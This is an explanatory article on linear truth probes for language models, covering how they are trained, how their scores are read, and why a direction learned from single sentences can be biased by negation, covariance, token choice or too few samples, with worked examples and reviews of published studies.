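# Whether truth probes trained on single sentences find a universal direction

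## What a truth probe is and how it is trained

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a sentence is true from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. Its only input is one vector of these numbers, usually the one for the last token of a short sentence such as "The city of Paris is in France.", and its output is a score. Most truth probes are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the vector by a weight and add up the results. When a linear probe works, a flat boundary in the model's internal space separates true sentences from false ones, and researchers often call the direction across that boundary the model's "truth direction". Such a direction would be useful because language models sometimes output falsehoods even when other evidence suggests they have the right information. Researchers disagree about whether a single direction can separate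 true from false sentences of all kinds, or only sentences like those in the probe's training set.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back, a process that *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) describes as a running sum. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one token after one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is often used in this research, has 32 layers, and each activation consists of 4,096 numbers. If every word of the Paris sentence is one token, the sentence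 has eight tokens with the full stop, so a researcher has 256 activations to choose from.

Information moves between tokens only through attention, a component of every layer. In the usual left-to-right models, attention at a given token can draw only on that token and earlier ones. The activation at "Paris" is therefore the same whether the sentence goes on to place Paris in France or in Australia. Only the activation at the full stop can depend on the complete sentence. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) probe the final token for this reason in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, and *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) gives the same explanation for why the final token is the most common choice in probes of answers.

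The architecture allows the last token to carry a summary of the sentence, but doesn't guarantee that a model stores one there. Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested this in *The Geometry of Truth* by copying activations from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one. The swaps that moved the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE" included copying at the statement's last word and full stop.

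### One probe from start to finish

The work starts with labelled sentences. Marks and Tegmark built several sets that later studies reuse, each with a fixed template:

| Dataset | Template | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of [city] is in [country]. | "The city of Baghdad is in China." (false) |
| Negated cities | The city of [city] is not in [country]. | "The city of Paris is not in Australia." (true) |
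| Size comparison | x is larger than y; a twin set has "smaller" | "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." (false) |
| Spanish-English translation | The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'. | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." (false) |

A classifier will use any difference between the true and false sentences, so it matters how the dataset is built. For each city, Marks and Tegmark wrote one true and one false sentence, and they drew the wrong countries in the same proportions as the correct ones, so a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other. They also kept to facts that the models almost certainly know. A probe is trained to predict labels about the world from the model's activations, so it can reveal the model's own assessment only where that assessment matches the labels. As they acknowledge, data limited to such easy facts cannot be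 used to distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

Poulis and colleagues use 1,594 city sentences, half of them true. They feed each sentence to the model on its own and save the activation at the full stop in one layer. They set aside 478 sentences for testing and keep 1,116 for training. Next they centre the data, which means that they compute the average training activation $\mu$ and subtract it from every activation. This places the cloud of points around the origin, so the probe needs no separate offset and its direction is all there is to learn. Then they fit a logistic regression:

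$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation and $w$ is the probe direction, with one weight for each of the activation's 4,096 numbers. The dot product $w \cdot (h - \mu)$ is the sentence's score, and $\sigma$ turns it into a probability, so a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes 0.88. Training adjusts $w$ in small steps to minimize the average of $-\log p(\text{correct label})$, with a penalty on large weights. It does not change the language model. The researchers then score the 478 unseen sentences.

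This procedure gives one direction for one layer. Poulis and colleagues repeat it at every layer. Most earlier work chose a single layer in advance, either through swapping experiments like the one above or by finding the layer where true and false activations are furthest apart relative to their spread.

The mean-difference direction needs no training steps at all:

$$\theta = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

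where $\mu^{+}$ is the average activation of the true sentences and $\mu^{-}$ that of the false ones. A sentence's score is again its dot product with the direction. For test sentences of the same kind as the training sentences, Marks and Tegmark add a correction and use $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, where $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance, a table of how activations vary among sentences that share a truth value. The correction gives less weight to directions in which sentences vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth. They prove that if the true and false activations form two bell-shaped clouds of the same shape, the corrected direction is the one logistic regression finds given unlimited data. Without the correction, the two methods can return quite different vectors from the same sentences.

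The choice of what to subtract also matters. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction for picking the right option in multiple-choice science questions. They first took the average activation after a correct answer and subtracted the average after no answer. In the model Gemma-2-2B, this direction gave 27.6% accuracy, barely better than guessing among four options, because it mostly captured whether any answer was present. When they subtracted the average for wrong answers instead, accuracy rose to 66.5%, using only fifty labelled questions.

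### How to read the scores

AUROC measures how well a probe ranks true items above false ones. Suppose three true sentences score 2.0, 1.1 and 0.2, and two false ones score 0.6 and −1.5. The true sentence scores higher in five of the six possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means every false sentence outranks every true one, so the direction separates the groups perfectly but with the sign reversed.

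Accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on the threshold between "true" and "false". With a threshold of zero, the probe in this example gets four of five sentences right. If we add 3 to every score and keep the same threshold, the probe calls every sentence true and gets only three right, while the AUROC stays at 0.83.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors by dividing their dot product by the product of their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. The vectors (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are at right angles and have a cosine of 0, and opposite vectors have a cosine of −1. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.2 between two probes is far larger than chance would normally produce. Two probes with a low cosine can still rank the same sentences in much the same order.

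Even a high probe score is hard to interpret on its own. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes placing each score between a floor, the score achievable from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, the score achievable from the full input. If the last word alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.80, we would learn little about the model from a probe that reached 0.85.

### Where the method came from

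Burns, Ye and colleagues began the work on truth probes in December 2022 with *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They worried that people would become unable to label the answers of more capable models, so they wanted a method that needed no labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, completes each yes-no question once with "Yes" and once with "No". It subtracts each group's average activation from that group, so that a probe can't separate the groups just by detecting which word was used. It then trains a linear probe to give the two versions probabilities that add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation, and that stay away from one half. Across ten datasets, this reached an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers.

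In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 sentences labelled true or false on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small nonlinear neural network on the activations for the final word and always tested it on a topic left out of training. Average accuracy at the best layer was 71% for one language model and 83% for another. When they shuffled the labels at random as a check, the network fitted only 62.5% of its training sentences, compared with 86.4% with the real labels, so it was not simply memorising.

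Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on each attention head (each layer has several, working in parallel), using questions joined to answers. The probe on the best head reached 83.3% accuracy. Marks and Tegmark then built their templated datasets, partly in response to the finding that Azaria and Mitchell's classifier failed on sentences containing "not".

Li and colleagues also used their directions to steer what a model wrote. Steering replaces an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha\theta$ while the model runs, where $\theta$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Ablation does the opposite and removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. Both interventions test whether the model uses the information a probe detects, which the probe's accuracy cannot show. A probe may detect information that is present in the activations but plays no part in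 producing the output, in which case adding or removing it should change little. Li and colleagues found that steering roughly doubled one model's rate of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions.

### Two things called truth

Some probes predict whether a statement that the model reads is true, while others predict whether an answer that the model wrote is correct. The two kinds of probe should sometimes give different scores for the same text. Suppose a model reads "The city of Baghdad is in China. True or false?" and writes "False". The statement is false but the answer is correct, so a probe for the statement's truth should give a low score and a probe for the answer's correctness should give a high one.

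Marks and Tegmark study only statements. They explicitly exclude question answering, and under their definition "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) studies answers that models generate, and reads activations at the words that contain the answer, which may be in the middle of a long reply. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether activations predict a correct answer before the model has committed to one. Much of that signal reflected how hard the question was, though the activations still separated right from wrong attempts at the same question. The probes of Li and colleagues and of Armstrong and colleagues cover a case between statements and generated answers, in which the model reads a question together with an answer that someone else supplied.

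Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on prepared sentences and on 245 factual sentences that the model OPT-6.7b generated and three people checked. The layer that gave 71% accuracy on the prepared sentences gave 60% on the generated ones. Part of the drop came from the classification threshold, because the classifier called about 70% of the generated sentences true when fewer than half were. With a stricter threshold, a different layer, the 28th, reached 71%. They had no good guess as to why the best layer changed.

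### What "universal" could mean

*Truth is Universal* (2024) describes a truth direction as a direction in the activation space of some layer along which true and false statements separate. That leaves open which statements, and at which token. A claim that the direction is universal could mean that it keeps working across any of the following:

- **Topics:** from cities to companies or animals.
- **Sentence forms:** from "is in" to "is not in", or to two claims joined by "and".
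- **Tokens:** from the full stop to the country's name, or to a word that follows the sentence.
- **Layers:** from an early layer of the model to a late one.
- **Tasks:** from recalling where a city is to checking that 37 + 15 = 52, or to judging an answer.
- **Contexts:** from a sentence on its own to the same sentence after an instruction, inside a conversation or as part of a lie.
- **Models:** from one language model to another.

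Universality across models can only mean that the same procedure finds a working direction in each model, which is a weaker claim than the other kinds of universality. An activation has 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2b and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, so a vector from one can't be used directly in the other.

Evidence that a probe generalizes in one of these ways does not show that it generalizes in the others. Azaria and Mitchell's main test varied the topic. Marks and Tegmark varied topic, sentence form and model size within one family of models, and trained their probes at one token and one layer of each model. Poulis and colleagues varied layer, task and instructions in four models of up to 9 billion parameters, always at the final token. A direction that works for every topic and sentence form in Marks and Tegmark's collection might still fail one token earlier, or on the same sentence halfway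 through a conversation.

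## Why a direction learned at one token can be biased

A probe direction can separate its training sentences perfectly and still differ from the direction along which the model represents truth, if the model has one. This can happen for four main reasons. Another feature may track truth in the training set. The probe may tilt to cancel variation unrelated to truth. Part of the signal may be specific to the token the probe reads. And there may be too few sentences to determine a single direction. Fixing one of these problems often leaves the others unsolved. Nobody knows the right direction for a real model in advance, so each problem is easiest to see in a small example with invented numbers.

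### Features that track truth in the training set

The direction from false to true sentences is often similar across datasets, but sometimes quite different. In the first version of their paper, Marks and Tegmark proposed three possible explanations. The model might have no truth direction, only directions for features such as the size of a number or the link between a city and its country, each of which happens to correlate with truth in one dataset. It might represent truth separately for each type of statement, such as negated sentences or comparisons. Or it might have a single truth direction alongside other features that correlate with truth in only some datasets, in which case a probe trained on one dataset would learn a mixture of the truth direction and those features.

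In their later version, Marks and Tegmark give close association as an example of such a feature. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, which goes with truth in "Beijing is in China" but with falsehood in "Beijing is not in China." A probe trained only on affirmative sentences cannot distinguish truth from close association.

A formula from *Truth is Universal* makes the mixture precise. After we subtract the average for the topic, a statement's activation is approximately

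$$a = t\,G + t\,p\,P$$

where $t$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and the polarity $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector $G$ is a general truth direction. The vector $P$ points towards truth in affirmative sentences and towards falsehood in negated ones.

For illustration, let $G = (1, 0)$ and $P = (0, 2)$. A mean-difference probe trained on affirmative sentences sees true ones at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2), so its direction lies along (1, 2). With a shorter $P$ of (0, 0.5), the same procedure gives a direction along (1, 0.5). The scores come out as follows:

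| Statement | Activation, long $P$ | Score | Activation, short $P$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | (1, 2) | 5 | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 |
| False, affirmative | (−1, −2) | −5 | (−1, −0.5) | −1.25 |
| True, negated | (1, −2) | −3 | (1, −0.5) | 0.75 |
| False, negated | (−1, 2) | 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.75 |

Both probes are perfect on affirmative sentences. With the long $P$, the probe scores every negated sentence backwards, an AUROC of 0, and with the short $P$ it gets them all right. The general rule follows from multiplying the learned direction by the activation of a true negated sentence:

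$$(G + P)\cdot(G - P) = |G|^2 - |P|^2$$

The probe ranks false negated sentences above true ones whenever $P$ is longer than $G$. In the example the two vectors are perpendicular, but the rule holds at any angle because the cross terms cancel. If the lengths are equal, every negated sentence scores zero and the probe can't rank them.

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences removes the problem, at least in this model. The average true activation is then $G$ and the average false one is $-G$, so $P$ cancels out of the difference. But a few negated sentences may not be enough. With the long $P$ and a training set that is three-quarters affirmative, the direction lies along (1, 1), and a true negated sentence still scores −1. Its score becomes positive only when the affirmative share falls below 62.5%.

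The longer of the two vectors can differ by layer. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains. At layer 7 the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 0.38 and the general one about 0.1, which would make $P$ roughly twice as long as $G$ if we treat variance as squared length. By the middle layers the general direction explained more. A researcher who trains on affirmative sentences alone could therefore get an inverted probe at one layer and a working one at another, using the same sentences and model.

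The second and third hypotheses are harder to tell apart than they look. Define $A = G + P$ and $N = G - P$. Affirmative sentences then sit at $\pm A$ and negated ones at $\pm N$, which is exactly what we would see if the model had a separate truth direction for each type. If $G$ and $P$ are perpendicular and equally long, $A$ and $N$ are perpendicular too, even though the shared direction $G$ separates true from false in both types.

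Low cosines between datasets are therefore weak evidence that there are several truth directions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), directions learned separately from TruthfulQA and from HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated answers, had an absolute cosine of only 0.08. The two training sets yield different vectors, but those vectors may still share a component.

A better test uses a third type of statement. If $G$ is real, a direction learned from affirmative and negated sentences should also work on other types, such as two claims joined by "or". If the model has a separate direction for each type, there is no reason to expect this. The general direction in *Truth is Universal* passed this test on joined claims, which favours a shared direction for those forms. But the city sentences remained separable even after the researchers removed both $G$ and $P$ from the activations. A direction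 they trained on the remaining activations failed on other topics, so the model also has features that track truth within only one topic.

Marks and Tegmark argue against the first hypothesis because it would require a non-truth feature that both tracks truth in all their datasets and affects the model's output. They find the third hypothesis more consistent with their results, though they acknowledge that uncertainty remains. Their argument rules out features like number size, but not "commonly believed", because their data can't separate it from "true".

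Truth and falsehood may have separate directions rather than lie at opposite ends of one axis. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), classifiers learned one direction for "is true" and another for "is false" in 16 models. Effective rank measures how many independent directions a set of vectors spans, and it would be 1 if these two were exactly opposite. It was 1.73 for one kind of classifier and 1.93 for the kind that generalized better. If those values reflect the models and not just the classifiers, a single score from false to true leaves out part of how the models represent truth and falsehood.

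### Why the best detector tilts away from truth

A probe can miss the truth direction even when no other feature in the training set correlates with truth. This can happen when another feature varies among the sentences independently of truth and its direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark illustrate this with hypothetical data and suggest that such overlap between features may be typical in large networks.

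The reason is that a good detector needs a large gap between the classes relative to the spread of scores within each class. Let $d$ be the mean difference and $\Sigma$ the within-class covariance. For a direction $w$ the gap is $w \cdot d$ and the variance of the scores is $w^\top \Sigma w$, so the quantity to maximize is

$$J(w) = \frac{(w \cdot d)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

Setting its gradient to zero gives $\Sigma w \propto d$, so $w \propto \Sigma^{-1} d$. This is the corrected mean-difference direction from the previous section. It points along $d$ only when $\Sigma$ scales $d$ without turning it.

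Take another invented example, with

$$d = (2, 0), \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Truth moves only the first coordinate. The covariance is what we would get from background noise of variance 1 in every direction, plus a nuisance feature of variance 8 along the diagonal (1, 1). Inverting $\Sigma$ gives a best detector along (5, −4), about 39 degrees away from the truth direction. If the two classes are bell-shaped, the AUROC of any direction is

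$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot d}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top \Sigma w}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mean difference reaches 0.74 and the tilted detector 0.85.

The negative weight on the second coordinate is useful even though that coordinate contains no information about truth. The coordinate measures the nuisance feature, which also disturbs the first coordinate, so subtracting it removes some of the disturbance.

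The subtraction helps only while the nuisance feature behaves as it did in training. Suppose that in a new dataset truth still moves the first coordinate by 2, but the two coordinates no longer vary together. The tilted detector's AUROC falls to 0.69, while the mean difference stays at 0.74. If the correlation reverses, so that the 4s in $\Sigma$ become −4s, the tilted detector's AUROC falls to 0.64. The tilted detector is then less accurate than the mean difference, although it was more accurate on the training data. This is a good reason to apply the correction only to the kinds of sentence used in training, as Marks and Tegmark do.

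Neuroscientists encountered the same problem earlier. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish between a filter and a pattern. A filter is the set of weights that best extracts a signal from the recording channels, and a pattern describes how strongly the signal appears in each channel. Suppose one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and a second records only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), which subtracts the heartbeat, but the pattern is (1, 0) because only the first channel contains the brain signal. A surgeon who used the filter weights as a map of brain function might operate in the wrong place.

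In their second example, two classes differ only in the first channel, but the best classifier gives the second channel twice as much weight as the first. The classifier's output correlates with the class at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second.

Haufe and colleagues also prove how to get from one to the other. For a single signal, the pattern is proportional to $\Sigma_x w$, where $w$ is the filter and $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance of all the data, both classes together. In the example with the nuisance feature,

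$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ -4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 14 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which points straight along the truth direction again. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, apply this result to truth probes. For the best linear detector, the pattern is always the mean difference, which gives a reason to expect that the direction that detects truth best need not be the one that changes it best.

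The conversion undoes the tilt but can't remove a confound. In the example with only affirmative sentences, the pattern is (1, 2) because true and false affirmative sentences do differ in that way. We would need different training sentences to see that part of the difference belongs to $P$.

### Signals specific to one token

A model might also represent truth differently at different tokens. The activation at a full stop helps predict the start of a new sentence, while the activation at "and" helps predict another clause, so there is no obvious reason to expect the model to represent the same fact identically at both.

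A simple model of this splits the truth signal at token $i$ into two parts:

$$v_i = c + s_i$$

Here $c$ is shared by all tokens and $s_i$ is specific to one. Suppose, again for illustration, that $c$ has squared length 1, each $s_i$ has squared length 3, and all these vectors are perpendicular to each other. Then $v_i$ has length 2 and its cosine with $c$ is $1/2$, so a probe trained at one token would learn a direction 60 degrees away from the shared one. The directions learned at two different tokens would have a cosine of $1/4$.

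Averaging the directions from $n$ tokens keeps $c$ intact and shrinks the rest, because perpendicular vectors partly cancel out:

$$\cos\left(\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i v_i,\; c\right) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 3/n}}$$

With three tokens the cosine is 0.71, and with twelve it is 0.89. To see what this does to a probe, add noise of variance 1 in every direction and compute the AUROC at a token from the training set and at a new one:

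| Direction | Training token | New token |
|---|---|---|
| Learned at one token | 0.998 | 0.76 |
| Averaged over twelve tokens | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Shared part $c$ alone | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe trained at a single token is nearly perfect there but loses accuracy at other tokens, where the averaged direction does much better despite being less accurate at the training token. A researcher who picks the probe with the best held-out accuracy at the training token would therefore choose the one that transfers worst.

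This calculation assumes that every token in the average carries the truth signal. In "The city of Paris is in France." only the last word and the full stop can carry it, and averaging over those two tokens gives a cosine of just 0.63. Averaging over twelve such tokens would require text that continues after the statement. If every true sentence is paired with a false one that begins the same way, the earlier tokens don't bias the average difference, but they don't add any signal either.

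The calculation also assumes that the token-specific parts are perpendicular. If each pair has a cosine of 0.2, perhaps because all the tokens are punctuation marks, averaging over twelve tokens gives 0.75 instead of 0.89, and adding more tokens can't raise it above 0.79. Averaging also doesn't reduce confounds that are present at every token. For example, once a sentence contains "not", the polarity-sensitive vector $P$ may appear at every later token, so averaging over those tokens won't remove it. If there is no shared part, averaging produces a direction that works a little at each training token and not at all at new ones.

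Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) objected in *Truth Forest* that earlier methods always took activations from the last token of a question and answer. The answer is complete by then, so the activation may reflect how the model evaluates a given answer, which could differ from its state while producing one. Their alternative, Random Peek, cuts each answer off at a random point and takes the activation at the last remaining token. In their experiments, it contributed more to truthful output than their other main change. However, the label still describes the complete answer, so if an answer goes wrong only in its final word, most of the cut-off versions are labelled false while containing nothing false.

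We would have to measure real activations to know whether they resemble this model, but there is at least one sign that token identity matters. When Marks and Tegmark read activations at the last word instead of the full stop, the activations sometimes clustered by that word, with all sentences ending in "China" together whether they were true or false.

### Fewer sentences than dimensions

The 1,116 training sentences of Poulis and colleagues span at most 1,116 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions, leaving at least 2,980 in which the sentences do not vary. We can add any vector from those remaining dimensions to the probe direction without changing a single training score, although it may change the score of a new sentence. Unless the activations are linearly dependent, we can also find a direction that fits any labels we assign to the sentences, even random ones. A perfect fit to the training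 set is therefore no evidence that a direction means anything, and accuracy on held-out sentences is evidence only about sentences of that kind.

Several directions can separate the training sentences, and the training method determines which one the probe learns. Without a penalty, logistic regression on separable data moves towards the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest sentences. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this direction can include features unrelated to the concept, even when the concept's own features separate the data perfectly. The unrelated features only need to agree with the labels on the sentences closest to the boundary.

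Suppose the first coordinate is truth and the second is an irrelevant feature. Two true sentences lie at (1, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), and two false ones at (−1, −0.5) and (−3, 0.5). Truth alone separates them with a margin of 1. The irrelevant feature has the same sign as truth for the two sentences nearest the boundary and the opposite sign for the other two. Tilting the direction to (1, 0.5) therefore widens the margin to 1.12, so the maximum-margin probe tilts by 27 degrees. Kumar and colleagues were concerned with methods that delete a concept from a model by removing the probe direction. If the probe is tilted, these methods also delete part of another feature. Ablation experiments with truth directions could have the same problem.

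The covariance correction also fails when there are fewer sentences than dimensions, because the estimated $\Sigma$ then has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore add a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal, so the truth direction a researcher reports depends partly on the choice of $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows, the tilt shrinks and the direction approaches the plain mean difference. In the example with the nuisance feature, the angle is 39 degrees at $\lambda = 0$ and 22 degrees at $\lambda = 5$.

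The mean difference avoids the tilt, but it still has sampling error. Suppose each of 4,096 coordinates varies independently with variance 1, truth shifts the average by a vector of length 4, and we have 558 true and 558 false sentences. The estimated direction would have a cosine of about 0.72 with the real one. Two researchers using different sentences would get directions with a cosine of about 0.52 with each other, yet both directions would rank new sentences of the same kind with an AUROC of about 0.98. This sampling error therefore has little effect on ranking those sentences, but it weakens claims about what the vector represents.

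### When the direction transfers and the threshold does not

A probe's threshold can fail even when its direction works. Suppose true sentences score +1 and false ones −1, but affirmative sentences also score 1.5 higher and negated ones 1.5 lower, whatever their truth value. True affirmative sentences then score 2.5 and false ones 0.5, while true negated sentences score −0.5 and false ones −2.5. Within each group, the probe ranks every true sentence above every false one. But a threshold of zero classifies every affirmative sentence as true and every negated one as false, misclassifying half of them. If we pool the groups, the AUROC is 0.75.

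A mild version of this occurs in real models. *Truth is Universal* reports that affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds along the general truth direction, so its method also learns a polarity direction and uses it to correct for the difference. Marks and Tegmark found that many of their training sets did not determine the best threshold, and they did not try to solve this problem.

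They instead subtracted each dataset's own average before scoring it, which removes shifts between datasets. This is reasonable for studying directions, but it makes a probe look easier to use than it is, because the subtraction requires a batch of similar sentences, roughly half of them true. Someone checking a single claim has no such batch, and if all the claims in a batch are true, subtracting the average pushes about half of their scores below zero.

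### Is the fault in the probe or in the model?

If a probe fails because of covariance or a shortage of sentences, a better direction exists and a better procedure could find it. If the model has only separate directions for each type of statement, or has not computed truth by the layer in question, no procedure will find a universal direction there. Marks and Tegmark found signs of the second kind of failure. In a 13-billion-parameter model, the direction separating true from false sentences was opposite for "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences. In a 70-billion-parameter model, both types separated along a common direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models represent more abstract features, and that a model may also build up such features from layer to layer.

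In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) ask why a model trained only to predict text would develop a truth direction. They argue that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that detects a falsehood can expect more of them and predict the next words better. In a corpus of news articles, they found that two events from the same article were both labeled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. The labels describe whether an event happened, so this is only indirect evidence that false statements appear near each other.

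They tested the idea with tiny models trained on four-token sequences of two subjects, each followed by its attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. Knowing which case applies reduces the prediction error on the second attribute by up to the entropy of $\rho$. That entropy is 1 bit when $\rho$ is 0.5 and 0.08 bits when $\rho$ is 0.99.

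A truth direction emerged even at $\rho = 0.99$, but late. The model memorized the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and it long continued to predict the correct second attribute even after a false first one. A linear probe began to separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches, and at about the same time the model became less confident after a falsehood. A higher $\rho$ delayed this further. When every training sequence was true, no truth direction appeared, although one did appear in a simpler version of the model with fixed attention.

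At the attribute, the mechanism retrieves the memorized answer and subtracts the one in the text. The result is a short vector if the two match and a long one if they differ, and the direction of the long vector depends on the particular fact. True sequences therefore lie near the centre with false ones scattered around them, so no flat boundary can separate the two groups.

Normalization, a standard step that rescales each vector to a fixed length, can let a single threshold separate true sequences from false ones. Suppose every vector also has one constant coordinate equal to 1, while the rest has length 1 for a true sequence and 3 for a false one. Rescaling each vector to length 1 makes the constant coordinate 0.71 for true sequences and 0.32 for false ones, so a threshold between those values separates the two. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, this separation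 at the attribute is impossible without normalization and possible with it.

If real models work in a similar way, we should expect the truth direction to have limits that don't come from the probe. The mechanism depends on a memorized fact, so it would give no signal for a fact the model never learned. It also treats the most frequent answer in the training data as the true one. The token where truth is encoded varies too. In versions with several layers, some training runs encoded truth at the first attribute and copied it to the next subject, while others encoded it only at the next subject. A probe at the first attribute would therefore work on one model and fail on another that had learned the same task.

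The experiments leave open whether the truth direction is universal. The invented data contained a single relation between subjects and attributes. For English sentences, the researchers trained each small model on one relation at a time and left generalization between relations for later work. They describe their mechanism as one possible route, probably not the only one. They also tested one of the theory's predictions in Llama-3-8B and found that the correct final word of a statement was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. This fits the idea that the model tracks truth across neighbouring sentences, but doesn't show that it uses the same mechanism.

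*Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) argues that no probe, linear or not, can be right about every sentence. It adapts Alfred Tarski's proof that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain a complete definition of its own truth. A sentence can state that the probe scores that very sentence as false. If the probe does so, the sentence is true, and if the probe scores it as true, the sentence is false, so the probe is wrong either way. A probe with scores between 0 and 1 can consistently give "This sentence is not true" a score of 0.5, but a sentence claiming that its own score is below 0.5 brings the contradiction back. Jansma also trained a small probe on Qwen3.5-4B with 120 sentences. It classified 94% of 36 held-out sentences correctly and gave scattered scores to the paradoxical ones. The argument is sound, but it applies only to sentences that refer to the probe or to their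 own truth. It doesn't rule out a single direction that correctly scores every sentence about cities, chemistry or arithmetic.

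## Tests that change one feature of the sentence

If a probe direction represents truth, editing a sentence should change its score only when the edit changes whether the sentence is true. Researchers can check this by changing only one feature of a sentence, for instance by adding "not" or a second claim, or by misspelling a word. They tested negation first, and the early probes failed on it.

### Negation breaks the early probes

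Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA-30b. They read the activation at the last word in three late layers of the model's 60. They then negated some of the test sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

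| Test sentences | Training sentences | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Affirmative, other topics | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts | Affirmative, other topics | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts | Affirmative, all topics, plus negated company claims | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Company claims | Affirmative, other topics | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
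| Negated company claims | Affirmative, other topics | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
| Negated company claims | Affirmative, all topics, plus negated facts | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

An accuracy of 37% means that the activations contain information about the answer, because reversing every prediction would give 63%. We would expect this result from a probe that relies partly on a feature whose link with truth reverses under negation, such as the polarity-sensitive vector $P$.

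The third row is more surprising, because these probes barely beat guessing even though they had trained on the affirmative version of every fact in the test and on 550 negated company claims. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned something that merely correlates with truth. But the negated claims made up only about 3% of the training sentences, which may do little to correct a biased direction, so the experiment doesn't show whether a balanced training set would have worked. Levinstein and Herrmann expected more negated examples to produce better probes.

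They also tested contrast-consistent search, Burns and colleagues' method for training probes without labels. As the method requires, the probabilities the probes assigned to a sentence and its negation added up to nearly one, but the probes' accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%. At layer 56 the average output was 0.99 for affirmative sentences and 0.01 for negated ones, so the probe had mostly learned to detect negation. Subtracting each group's average activation should prevent this in a linear probe, but these probes had a hidden layer and could use other differences between the groups.

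### Training on a statement and its opposite

Marks and Tegmark tested the obvious remedy of training on pairs of datasets in which a misleading feature correlates with truth in one and with falsehood in the other. Adding negated city sentences to the plain ones improved average accuracy on the datasets left out of training. Most of the gain came from negated sentences about translation, so the result mainly shows that training on sentences with "not" helps a probe classify other sentences with "not".

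Marks and Tegmark's number sentences give better evidence. On "x is larger than y", a probe can succeed by detecting that the first number is bigger. Adding "x is smaller than y" makes that feature useless, because it now goes with falsehood as often as with truth. The addition improved transfer to other datasets, though none of them resembles a number comparison. In the first version of the paper, probes trained only on number comparisons reached more than 92% accuracy on Spanish-English translations in LLaMA-13B. In the later version, these probes exceeded 95% in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models with every training method used.

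The probes might detect plausible text rather than truth. For the translation sentences, truth and the log probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to the text correlate at 0.95, so a probe for plausibility would do well on those sentences. For the negated versions, the correlation is −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most likely country is France, which makes the sentence false.

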